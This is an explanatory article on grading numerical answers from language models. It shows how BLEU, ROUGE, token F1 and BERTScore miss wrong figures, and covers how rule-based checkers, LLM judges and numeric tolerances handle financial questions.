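# Using a language model to grade numerical answers, and why word-overlap scores miss wrong numbers

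## Wrong numbers, invented numbers and the ways answers are graded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now answer questions about annual reports, tax forms and other documents full of figures. To find out how often the answers are right, developers have to grade them, often by the thousand. They usually check whether each generated answer (the candidate answer) agrees with a reference answer that counts as correct (the gold answer). People can do this, but slowly, and increasingly a second language model, called a "judge", does it instead.

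Numbers make the comparison harder because changing a single character can make a right answer wrong. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 16,552 questions about financial reports, includes a table of Microsoft's revenue by product for the years to June 2017, 2018 and 2019. One question is how much revenue came from LinkedIn in 2018. The table lists 5,259 under a header that includes "in millions", so the gold answer as a full sentence would be "Revenue from LinkedIn in 2018 was $5,259 million." The four candidate answers below are made up for illustration.

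| Candidate | Text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In fiscal 2018, LinkedIn brought in $5.259 billion. | Nothing |
| Transposed digits | Revenue from LinkedIn in 2018 was $5,529 million. | The figure is $270 million too high |
| Wrong scale | Revenue from LinkedIn in 2018 was $5,259 billion. | The figure is a thousand times too high |
| Invented figure | Revenue from LinkedIn in 2018 was $5,259 million, of which $3,140 million came from its commercial portion. | The excerpt gives no figure for the commercial portion |

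The only fully correct candidate looks least like the gold answer. The wrong-scale answer would make LinkedIn's revenue nearly fifty times that of the whole company, which was about $110 billion that year, so a reader who knows the business would catch it at once. The transposed figure, $5,529 million, is more dangerous in practice because it is plausible. As for the invented figure, a paragraph under the table mentions "the commercial portion of LinkedIn" as part of a larger total but gives no amount for it.

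### Numerical errors and fabricated answers

The transposed and wrong-scale candidates each contain a numerical error, meaning a figure that differs from the right one in value, sign, unit, scale or period. Scale errors often start with a table header. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that copied the right digits for a company's revenue but ignored the words "in millions". One system that Zhu and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, turning a share price of 0.22 into 0.22 million. It also got a sign wrong by subtracting 39% from 20% instead of 20% from 39%.

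Signs and reporting periods cause errors partly because financial documents have several conventions for each. A loss may appear in parentheses, with a minus sign, or with the word "loss" beside it, as *FinRetrieval* (2026) notes in its analysis of failed answers. A company's first fiscal quarter may also differ from the first calendar quarter, so a model can retrieve a real figure for the wrong three months.

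A fabricated answer, which is one form of hallucination, states a figure or fact that neither the source nor the gold answer supports. The clearest cases arise when the document lacks the requested information. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking mortgage documents, gives the example of a payslip that shows the end date of the pay period but no start date. The correct output leaves the start date empty, while a faulty one fills in the payment date.

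The same payslip shows why the two kinds of mistake are easy to confuse. It lists five deductions that add up to 7,733.44, but the printed total is 7,633.44, and the system has to say whether that total is right. In one output, the system changes a deduction of 660.50 to 560.50, which makes the sum match the printed total. In another, it copies all five deductions correctly but adds them up wrongly, again getting 7,633.44. Both outputs wrongly conclude that the printed total is right, and only the working shows that the first used an invented number. Shu and colleagues therefore count the two mistakes separately, as "factual hallucination" and "numerical infidelity".

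Numerical errors and fabrications can be hard to tell apart. The figure 5,529 appears nowhere in Microsoft's table, so a strict reader might call it fabricated too. A workable test is whether the source contains a correct figure that the candidate should have given. The source gives LinkedIn's total revenue but not the commercial portion, so 5,529 is a numerical error and 3,140 is a fabrication. (By this test the altered deduction on the payslip would be a numerical error, although Shu and colleagues treat it as invented evidence.) A grader can find a wrong total by looking at the gold answer alone, but the gold answer doesn't include the commercial portion, so the grader needs the filing to establish that $3,140 million has no basis.

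Published studies differ in how they separate invented numbers from other wrong numbers. *FinSAgent* (2026) puts fabricated numbers in one group of errors and rounding, units, wrong periods and faulty arithmetic in another. *Fin-RATE* (2026) has a group very similar to the second, for finance-specific mistakes. *FinGround* (2026) lists revenue of $42.3 billion in place of $38.7 billion as a hallucination, and *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) has a category of "numerical hallucination" for such cases. A hallucination rate from one paper may therefore include mistakes that another paper counts under a different name.

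### Four ways to grade an answer

The oldest automatic method still in wide use is the word-overlap score, which counts the words or word sequences that the candidate shares with the gold answer. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU, one of the two best-known scores, in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. Lin published the other, ROUGE, two years later to evaluate summaries. Neither was originally a test of whether an answer is true. *ROUGE* explains that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the field's main summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. BLEU had already succeeded in translation, so Lin built a similar count for summaries. Roughly, BLEU measures how much of the candidate appears in the gold answer, and the basic form of ROUGE measures how much of the gold answer appears in the candidate.

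Question answering had less need of word-overlap scores while answers were short passages copied from a text, because a program could check for the same words. That changed when researchers began to collect free-form answers. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), annotators used plot summaries of books and film scripts to write questions and answers in their own words. Fewer than half of the answers appear verbatim in those summaries. A test for identical wording would have failed many good answers, so the team used "metrics for generated text", including BLEU and ROUGE. By 2020 this was the norm. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension Systems* (2020) reports that systems which write their own answers are scored with the same measures as translation and summarisation. *FeTaQA* (2021) applied these measures to questions about tables,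 and *From Table to Cell* (2026) still describes BLEU as standard practice on that dataset.

The scores were already available, inexpensive to run and repeatable, and they let researchers compare new systems with old ones. But they were borrowed from translation, where it makes some sense to give every word a share of the credit because quality depends on the whole sentence. In an answer about LinkedIn's revenue, nearly everything depends on one figure and its scale. *KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) criticizes overlap scores more generally for treating all words as equally important, whatever the question.

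An embedding score is designed to compare meaning rather than exact wording. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers (a vector) that a model has learned from large amounts of text, then measures how close the candidate's vectors are to those of the gold answer. The standard example is BERTScore. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for such a score with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares its meaning. An embedding score should handle the paraphrase about LinkedIn better for the same reason. It may not separate 5,259 from 5,529, however, because the two figures appear in identical contexts.

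A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, ignoring the surrounding prose, and compares it with the gold answer by fixed rules. Zhu and colleagues' checker gives a numerical answer credit only if the number multiplied by its scale exactly equals the gold value. They also changed an existing scoring program to keep minus signs, which it had dropped, because the sign matters in finance. Rules like these reject both the answer with transposed digits and the one with the wrong scale. They accept the paraphrase only if the program can convert billions to millions. Whether they accept the answer with the invented figure depends on which of its two numbers the program extracts.

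Many checkers allow a tolerance, the largest difference from the gold value that still counts as correct. Without one, a candidate answer that rounds LinkedIn's revenue to $5.26 billion would be marked wrong for being $1 million off. A tolerance of 1% would accept it. A tolerance of 6% would also accept the transposed figure, which is about 5% too high.

The last method is to use a language model as a judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this broadly as using language models to evaluate things by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. The verdict can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers or a selection from a list. A yes or no is the simplest version for checking figures. In *From Table to Cell*, for example, the judge receives the question, part of the table, the gold answer and the candidate, and replies "correct" or "incorrect".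 A judge may recognise $5.259 billion and $5,259 million as the same amount without a rule written for that case, but it may also miss two digits in the wrong order. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), who write from experience of validating AI systems for financial institutions, consider judges useful but "not a source of truth", and want them combined with deterministic rules and human review.

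### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

Any grader that must accept or reject answers can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer, such as the one with the transposed digits (a false acceptance), or reject a correct one, such as the paraphrase (a false rejection). The table adds made-up counts for a grader that marked 100 answers, 80 of which are actually correct.

| | Answer is correct (80) | Answer is wrong (20) |
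|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts (84) | 76, rightly accepted | 8, false acceptances |
| Grader rejects (16) | 4, false rejections | 12, rightly rejected |

A false acceptance lets a wrong figure through, perhaps into a loan decision, while a false rejection makes a good system look worse than it is or sends a person to check a correct answer. The two mistakes also offset each other in the overall score, which would be exactly right if there were equal numbers of each. This grader misgrades twelve answers, but it accepts 84 where 80 are correct, so it overstates the system's accuracy by only four points.

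Most studies report accuracy, the share of answers the grader grades correctly, which here is 88%. Many add precision and recall, which both require choosing one outcome as "positive". Precision is the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the truly positive cases the grader finds.

The choice of which answers count as "positive" makes a large difference. If "positive" means a correct answer, the example grader has a precision of 90% (76 of 84) and a recall of 95% (76 of 80). If it means a wrong answer, the same grader has a precision of 75% (12 of 16) and a recall of 60% (12 of 20). The first pair of figures makes the grader look excellent, even though it misses two in five wrong answers. Papers about hallucination detection, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, usually count a hallucination as positive, whereas papers about recognising correct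 answers tend to do the reverse. A recall of 95% is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows which kind of answer was counted as positive.

Recall can also mislead when a study sorts errors by type. Chen and colleagues calculate recall for each type as the share of those errors that the detector labelled correctly. If the detector flags a wrong revenue figure but labels it as a date error, the case lowers its recall for numerical errors, even though no wrong answer got through. A separate number, the share of errors that the detector missed altogether, measures false acceptances.

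Accuracy has a weakness of its own. A grader that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would still score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. It compares the observed agreement between two graders, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement to expect if each handed out verdicts at random in its usual proportions, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

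In the example, 80% of the answers are correct and the grader accepts 84%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the grader that accepts everything would get 0. Some studies use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two graders. Lee and colleagues use it to check whether the people who rated their answers agreed with one another, and follow a common guideline that values above 0.6 indicate "substantial" agreement.

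Such guidelines deserve some caution, because our imaginary grader falls just short of "substantial" even though it accepts 40% of the wrong answers. Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and the grader made each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, its accuracy would rise to 93% but its kappa would fall to 0.44.

### How researchers test a judge

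The most direct way to test a judge is to change a digit, a sign or a unit in a correct answer and check whether the judge still accepts it. Because researchers know what they changed, they can measure false acceptances separately for each kind of error. However, these planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes models make on their own.

Comparing a grader with human graders or a rule-based checker avoids that problem because the comparison can use real answers. But it measures only agreement, and the people or the rules may be wrong. A related approach rescores the same answers under different rules. Any change in the result must then come from the grading, so this shows how much a published score depends on the choice of grader, though not which grader is right.

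To test a judge for bias, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the length of an answer or the order of two candidate answers. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to something other than the figures. Finally, researchers can withhold the gold answer, so that the judge must find the right figure in the filing or work it out. Judges often have to do this once a system is in use, when nobody has written the answers in advance.

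## What the formulas of BLEU and ROUGE do with a wrong digit

BLEU and ROUGE both count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. A token is a word, a number or sometimes a punctuation mark. "Operating" is a 1-gram, "operating income" a 2-gram and "operating income rose" a 3-gram. Both formulas treat numbers the same way as words.

### The formulas

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the gold answer. A simple count would be easy to inflate. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, give the example of a candidate that reads "the the the the the the the", when the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. They therefore clip the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, which brings the precision down to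 2/7. For each length *n*, the clipped precision is

*p*<sub>n</sub> = (matching n-grams in the candidate, after clipping) / (all n-grams in the candidate)

The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and *e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup> if *c* ≤ *r*

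Here *c* is the number of tokens in the candidate, *r* is the number in the gold answer, and *e* is about 2.718. Without the penalty, a candidate could get high precision by being very short. Papineni and colleagues designed the formula for a whole test set, so they add up the matches and lengths of all the sentences before dividing. The same arithmetic works for a single answer.

ROUGE-N turns the fraction round and measures recall:

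ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (all n-grams in the gold answer)

ROUGE-1 therefore counts single tokens and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that both answers contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin shows the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. Its formula combines a recall *R* and a precision *P*:

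*R* = LCS / *r*, *P* = LCS / *c*, *F* = (1 + β²)*RP* / (*R* + β²*P*)

The number β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. When β = 1, the two count equally and the score, called F1, simplifies to 2 × LCS / (*r* + *c*). For the summarisation contest, Lin made β so large that only recall counted. Studies of question answering often use F1, as do the examples below.

### One wrong figure in fifteen tokens

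Suppose the gold answer is "Operating income rose to $512 million in fiscal 2024, up 8% from the prior year." It has 15 tokens if we count only words and numbers. The table shows the scores of five invented candidates against it.

| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer with 521 in place of 512 | No | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Gold answer with "billion" in place of "million" | No | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
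| Gold answer with "FY" in place of "fiscal" | Yes | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| "For the 2024 fiscal year, operating income was $512 million, an increase of 8%" | Yes | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0 |
| "$512 million" | Yes | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the first row, 14 of the 15 tokens match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 14/15. The wrong figure changes two of the gold answer's 14 pairs of neighbouring tokens ("to 512" and "512 million"), so ROUGE-2 is 12/14. The wrong figure also changes three of the 13 triples and four of the 12 runs of four. The candidate is as long as the gold answer, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is the fourth root of 14/15 × 12/14 × 10/13 × 8/12, or 0.80. Replacing "fiscal" with "FY" or making the income a thousand times too large changes the same number of n-grams.

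The two correct answers at the bottom score far lower. The paraphrase has all three numbers right, but no three consecutive tokens match the gold answer, so *p*<sub>3</sub> is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean was this harsh and expected such zeros to be extremely rare across a whole test set. Versions of BLEU for single sentences usually add a small correction to avoid them. "$512 million" is too short to contain any triples. Even if BLEU stopped at pairs, the brevity penalty would multiply the score by *e*<sup>1 − 15/2</sup>, or about 0.0015.

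To mark answers as correct or incorrect with ROUGE-L, researchers have to choose a cut-off score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, uses 0.3, following earlier work. At that cut-off, the answer with 521 passes easily, the paraphrase barely passes, and "$512 million" fails.

The same study has real cases of both mistakes. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" when the gold answer was "24 episodes". One of two tokens matches, so ROUGE-L is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a correct sentence of 12 tokens ending in 1813. The gold answer was "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the right answer fails.

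In the second case, the score depends only on length. When one answer is contained in the other, F1 is twice the shorter length divided by the sum of the two lengths. It falls below 0.3 when the longer answer has more than about 5.7 times as many tokens as the shorter one. If the gold answer is a single number, any candidate of six or more tokens therefore fails, however accurate it is. *The Illusion of Progress* found that ROUGE's most common error was marking overlong correct answers wrong, and human graders often disagreed with its results.

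### Why the size of the error drops out

The example generalises. Take an answer of *N* tokens and replace one of them with something else. Exactly one token no longer matches, so ROUGE-1 falls by 1/*N*, and so does ROUGE-L. An answer of *N* tokens contains *N* − *n* + 1 n-grams of length *n*. A token in the interior, meaning at least *n* − 1 places from either end, belongs to *n* of them. Each precision *p*<sub>n</sub> therefore falls by

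*n* / (*N* − *n* + 1)

This expression depends only on the length of the answer and the length of the n-gram, not on the value of the number. If the right figure is 512, then 513, 521 and 51,200 all lower the score by the same amount. A harmless rounding from 512.3 to 512 lowers it as much as an error by a factor of a hundred.

Multiplying the four precisions together gives a compact formula for BLEU after one interior replacement:

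BLEU = [(*N* − 5)(*N* − 7) / (*N*(*N* − 2))]<sup>1/4</sup>

For long answers the loss is roughly 2.5/*N*. As the next table shows, it shrinks quickly as the answer grows.

| Tokens in the answer | ROUGE-1 with one wrong figure | ROUGE-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

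A model can thus reduce the penalty for a wrong figure by surrounding it with wording that matches the gold answer. The penalty is also smaller when the figure comes last, because the last token belongs to only one n-gram of each length. A 15-token answer with a wrong number at the end gets a BLEU of 0.93, compared with 0.80 when the number is in the middle. This is a problem for financial answers, where the figure often comes at or near the end of the sentence.

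Some errors lower the score even less. If the gold answer is "Income was 512 in 2024 and 474 in 2023" and the candidate swaps the two incomes, both figures are attached to the wrong year, but ROUGE-1 is still 1 because every token is present. ROUGE-L falls to 0.78 because the order changed. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) warns of a similar mistake, a correct amount attached to the wrong metric, and adds that a changed negation or condition can reverse the meaning of a sentence while the wording stays close. In the main example, writing "down 8%" for "up 8%" loses one token match, the same as missing "FY".

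Additions have a different effect because they can lower precision but not recall. The LinkedIn answer with the invented commercial figure repeats the whole gold sentence and adds nine tokens. Its ROUGE-1 is 1 because nothing from the gold answer is missing. ROUGE-L F1 falls to 0.64 and BLEU to 0.41, but a true and useful nine-token addition with the same overlap would have lowered both scores by the same amount.

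Tokenisation can raise the score of a wrong number. Some programs split a number at the decimal point, so that 3.56 becomes the three tokens "3", "." and "56". A candidate with 3.65 then matches two of the three. If the reference is "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and the candidate differs only in having 3.65, ROUGE-1 is 3/4 if the program keeps the number whole and 5/6 if it splits it. The partial credit depends little on how close the candidate's number is to the correct one. Against 3.56, the figures 3.57, 3.99 and 9.56 each match two tokens of three, and so does 3.6, which is the correct figure rounded to one decimal place.

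An experiment on real financial writing fits this arithmetic, although it did not alter any numbers. In *Auditing the Evaluators*, Masid, Assis and colleagues (2026) took 72 commentaries on Brazilian companies, written in Portuguese by analysts, and changed them in several ways. When they replaced company names with other names, so that the text described a different company, BLEU stayed at 0.92 and ROUGE-1 at 0.96. The scores dropped to 0.19 and 0.70 when they replaced ordinary words with synonyms, which is a mostly harmless change.

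Masid and colleagues aimed for the same amount of noise in both cases, about 5% of the words in half of the sentences, but the scores suggest that the amounts differed. A ROUGE-1 of 0.70 implies that around 30% of the tokens no longer matched, compared with about 4% for the company names. The gap between 0.92 and 0.19 therefore mostly reflects how many words changed. This is still a problem for anyone using the scores to check facts, because a company name, like a figure, is usually one or two tokens.

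### Exact match and token F1

Two other scores, exact match and token F1, come from question answering. *SQuAD* (2016), a large collection of questions about passages of text, defines exact match as the percentage of answers identical to one of the gold answers. Token F1 gives partial credit: it treats the answer and the gold answer as unordered bags of tokens and computes F1 from the tokens they share. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

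Exact match rejects any figure with a wrong digit, but it also rejects many correct answers. Suppose the gold answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million, so this is 190 billion rupees) and the candidate is "19,000 crore". The candidate is still correct if the question makes the currency clear, yet exact match gives it 0. Token F1 gives it 0.8, because two tokens match out of two in the candidate and three in the gold answer, so a study that required a perfect F1 would also reject it. The wrong figure "Rs. 91,000 crore" gets a token F1 of 0.67, which is not much lower, and the correct "190 billion rupees" gets 0 on both scores.

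Human answers can fail exact match too. To estimate human performance, *SQuAD* compared one person's answers with other people's answers to the same questions. Exact match was 77.0%, and token F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches arose because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough", rather than because they disagreed about the answer.

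When the gold answer is a single token, such as a bare number, a wrong number gets a token F1 of zero because it shares nothing with the gold answer. But an answer with a wrong number can still score high if the gold answer is a full sentence, as it can under the other overlap scores. In the operating income example, the wrong answer with 521 gets a token F1 of 0.93 and the correct "$512 million" gets 0.25, almost the same as under ROUGE-L.

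Ignoring punctuation is risky when the answers are numbers. If a program deletes every punctuation mark, 3.56 becomes 356 and −5 becomes 5, so exact match would accept an answer that is a hundred times too large or has the wrong sign.

### How BERTScore compares two figures

BERTScore compares the vectors of individual tokens, each of which depends on the rest of the sentence. The program measures the similarity of every gold token to every candidate token by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each gold token keeps only its best match, and recall is the average of these:

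*R* = (1/*r*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> cos(**x**<sub>i</sub>, **y**<sub>j</sub>)

Here **x**<sub>i</sub> is the vector of the *i*-th gold token, **y**<sub>j</sub> is the vector of the *j*-th candidate token, and *r* is again the number of gold tokens. Precision does the same for each candidate token, and F1 combines the two.

BERTScore's matching is "greedy" because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired. BLEU's clipping prevents this kind of reuse. In the LinkedIn answer, BERTScore can pair the invented 3,140 with the gold answer's 5,259, even though the candidate's own 5,259 is already paired with it.

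This procedure never calculates the difference between the wrong figure and the right one. The vectors come from models that typically learn by predicting missing words, so figures that fit the same gap, such as 512 and 521, tend to get similar vectors. If those vectors have similarity *s* and the other tokens still match almost perfectly, the wrong figure lowers the score of an *N*-token answer by about (1 − *s*)/*N*. With a made-up similarity of 0.8, a 15-token answer loses 0.013, compared with 0.067 under ROUGE-1. An embedding score can therefore penalize a wrong digit less than the word-overlap scores it was meant to improve on.

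Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that BERTScore scored increases of 4% and 40% as more alike than increases of 3.56% and 4%. They trace this partly to the tokeniser, which splits 3.56 into three pieces that the model has to match separately. They also suggest that 4 pairs with 40 because the two share a digit. The second explanation is less convincing, since 40 is a single token in their example and the model does not receive its digits separately. Both numbers appear between "increased by" and a percent sign, and that shared context may well be enough to explain the pairing.

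Zhang and colleagues offer two adjustments, but neither accounts for how far apart two numbers are. One gives more weight to tokens that appear in fewer of the gold answers. This should help somewhat, because an unusual figure is rarer than "in" or "from". If 512 carried a third of the total weight, the made-up loss above would grow from 0.013 to 0.067. The loss would still depend on *s* rather than on the distance between 512 and 521. Zhang and colleagues also found that the weighting brought at most a small benefit in translation.

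The other adjustment makes the scores easier to read. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale them using a baseline from randomly paired sentences. Rescaling may make a raw 0.97 look less impressive, but it is linear, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one still does.

### When overlap scores are still useful

The best argument for BLEU and ROUGE applies to whole test sets rather than single answers. Papineni and colleagues write that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgments, but that these errors average out over a test set. Their evidence for this use was strong. Across five translators, three machines and two humans, BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the average ratings of ten native English speakers.

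Later tests mostly support the claim about averages. Zhang and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of whole systems translating into English from seven languages. The correlation was 0.97 or higher for six of them and 0.66 for Turkish. For individual sentences it was between about 0.15 and 0.42, but this was a different kind of correlation, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. For summaries of single news documents, Lin found correlations of 0.95 or more for all 17 versions of ROUGE in the 2002 data. ROUGE did less well on 100-word summaries of several documents, where the correlation for ROUGE-L was only about 0.5 in the 2001 data.

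The scores are also fast to compute and, with some care, reproducible. In a speed test by Zhang and colleagues, BLEU took 5.4 seconds to score 2,998 sentences. Reproducibility depends on the settings. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations using different common ways of splitting the text. The results differed by as much as 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, more than many of the improvements that papers reported. Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that splits the text itself and prints the settings it used. Two teams that use it with the same settings will get the same score for the same output, which is not guaranteed when a language model does the grading.

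Averaging scores over a test set doesn't help with wrong figures, because it removes random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose every gold answer had the form of the operating income example. One system copies the wording perfectly but gets the income wrong every time. Another gets every figure right but always writes "climbed" for "rose" and "FY" for "fiscal". The first system has a BLEU of 0.80 and the second 0.61, regardless of the size of the test set.

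The defence therefore holds when researchers want to measure wording, as in translation, or when the systems they compare make numerical errors about equally often. Researchers can also use an overlap score to detect that a system has changed its style or begun to leave out parts of the expected answer. They need to check the figures separately.

*FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, includes a check that extracts all the numbers from both answers, converts them to a common scale, and computes precision and recall on the numbers alone, with a tolerance of 1%. In the operating income example, 521 is 1.8% too high and does not match, so the candidate gets two of its three numbers right and scores 0.67. This is a much clearer warning than 0.93, although the candidate still gets credit for the year and the growth rate when the main figure is wrong. The tolerance also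 lets a wrong year pass if the program treats years like any other number, because 2023 is within 1% of 2024.

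## How a judge compares an answer with the gold answer

A language model can usually tell from the wording which figure answers the question, unlike a program that only compares numbers. But much of the remaining work is arithmetic, which ordinary code does more reliably. How well a judge does both depends heavily on its prompt, the written instructions it receives with each answer.

### From two texts to one verdict

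A judge usually receives the question, the gold answer and the candidate. The question often fixes the unit, the period or the number of decimal places. The finance judge in *Mint-Agent* (2026), for instance, accepts a figure without a unit if the question specifies one. Its instructions also forbid it to solve the question. The judge in *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, has the same instruction, probably because a judge with its own solution might use that instead of the gold answer. The drawback is that a mistake in the gold answer carries over into the verdict. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports such mistakes in MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. A few judges, including the one in *Fin-RATE*, also receive the source text and trace each number to it.

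The judge then has to find the candidate's final figure. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026) publish a detailed prompt for questions about company filings. They tell the judge to take the first unambiguous number that appears to answer the question. The judge in *Mint-Agent* looks for the final answer instead. The two rules can pick different numbers when a model states a figure, checks its work and then corrects itself.

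Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by prescribing a format. Lu and colleagues require every candidate to end with "The answer is:" and the result, so a program could extract it. *WorldDB* (Ganesan, 2026), which describes a memory system for chatbots, does use a program, which passes only the text after the last "Answer:" to the judge.

The judge next normalises the two figures, which means putting them into the same form. The judge in *FinRetrieval* treats "$1.5 billion", "1,500 million" and "1500000 thousand" as equal. Its rules also cover different ways of writing a negative figure. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from Japanese finance and accounting exams, treats numbers in Japanese characters as equal to the same numbers in Arabic digits. Ma and colleagues are stricter. If the question asks for millions of dollars, an answer in billions fails even when the amount is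 right, unless the candidate also converts it to millions and presents the result as its final answer.

The judge then compares the two figures and writes a verdict, which a program reads and adds to the total. The table separates the steps that need a reader from those that code could do exactly.

| Step | Needs reading | Code can do exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Find the figure | Choosing the number that answers the question | Copying whatever follows a fixed phrase |
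| Normalise | Recognising that "a loss of 40" means −40 | Removing commas, converting billions to millions |
| Compare | Deciding whether "about" in the gold answer allows a nearby value | Calculating the difference and checking it against the tolerance |
| Give a verdict | Deciding whether two explanations mean the same | Adding up points |
| Parse the verdict | Nothing, if the judge keeps to the format | Matching the verdict word |

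In most of these systems the language model does every step, including the arithmetic, except the last. *FinRetrieval* checked by hand all 524 answers that its judge had rejected in one part of the study, and found 13 false rejections. These mostly involved ambiguous signs, inconsistent rounding and answers that gave a value in several formats, so they arose in the middle three rows of the table or in extraction. The 2.5% error rate covers only rejections. The study did not check the roughly 3,500 answers that the judge had accepted, which would include any wrong figures it had missed.

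Moving the arithmetic into code helps only if the code reads numbers correctly. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* reports that MultiHiertt's official rule-based checker had faults with signs, units and precision. A sensible compromise is for the model to copy out the figure and its unit and for a program to do the arithmetic and comparison. The prompt by Ma and colleagues comes close to this by requiring the judge to record the value and unit it found in each answer as separate fields. A program could then redo the comparison and flag any verdict that disagrees with the result.

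### How tolerance works

Let *g* be the gold value and *c* the candidate's value. An absolute tolerance *a* allows a fixed difference:

|*c* − *g*| ≤ *a*

A relative tolerance *r* allows a fixed share of the gold value:

|*c* − *g*| ≤ *r* × |*g*|

For LinkedIn's revenue of $5,259 million, a relative tolerance of 1% allows a difference of about $53 million, which is harmless for most purposes. A judge would accept any answer from roughly $5,206 million to $5,312 million, including the rounded $5.3 billion.

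Suppose the gold answer is an interest rate of 4.25%. A relative tolerance of 1% accepts rates from about 4.21% to 4.29%. But "1%" could also mean one percentage point, an absolute tolerance that accepts rates from 3.25% to 5.25%. On a $500 million loan, a rate of 5.25% would add $5 million of interest a year. If the prompt allows "a 1% difference" without specifying which kind, the judge could apply either. Even the relative tolerance may be too loose for pricing a loan, since 0.04 points on $500 million is about $200,000 a year.

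Relative tolerance has its own problem with small numbers. If the correct change in profit is 0.1%, a 5% tolerance rejects 0.11%. Some graders therefore use whichever tolerance is larger:

|*c* − *g*| ≤ max(*a*, *r* × |*g*|)

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of ambiguous financial questions, uses this form in one experiment, with a tolerance of 5% of the gold value and a minimum of 0.5 points. The minimum applies when the gold value is below 10.

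The same study has a good method for choosing a tolerance, which is to work out what the likely wrong answers would be. For its tax questions it allows 8%. That is wide enough to forgive leaving out a 4% surcharge, but it still rejects an answer based on superseded tax rules, which would be 10% too low. For tax credits the tolerance is only 0.5%, because forgetting one withheld amount changes the answer by just 3.1%. In another case, the figures for two versions of the same investment fund differed by 0.75 points and the tolerance was 0.74. That was too close for comfort, so the researchers graded which version the answer named rather than its value. (A tighter tolerance would have changed only 28 of 1,591 scores in that experiment.)

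At the other extreme, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, allows no tolerance unless the gold answer specifies one. Its judge accepts 25.76 for 25.7600 but rejects 0.12 for 0.125. This rule is safe if the question states the required precision, but otherwise it will reject some reasonable answers.

### The same borderline answer under four prompts

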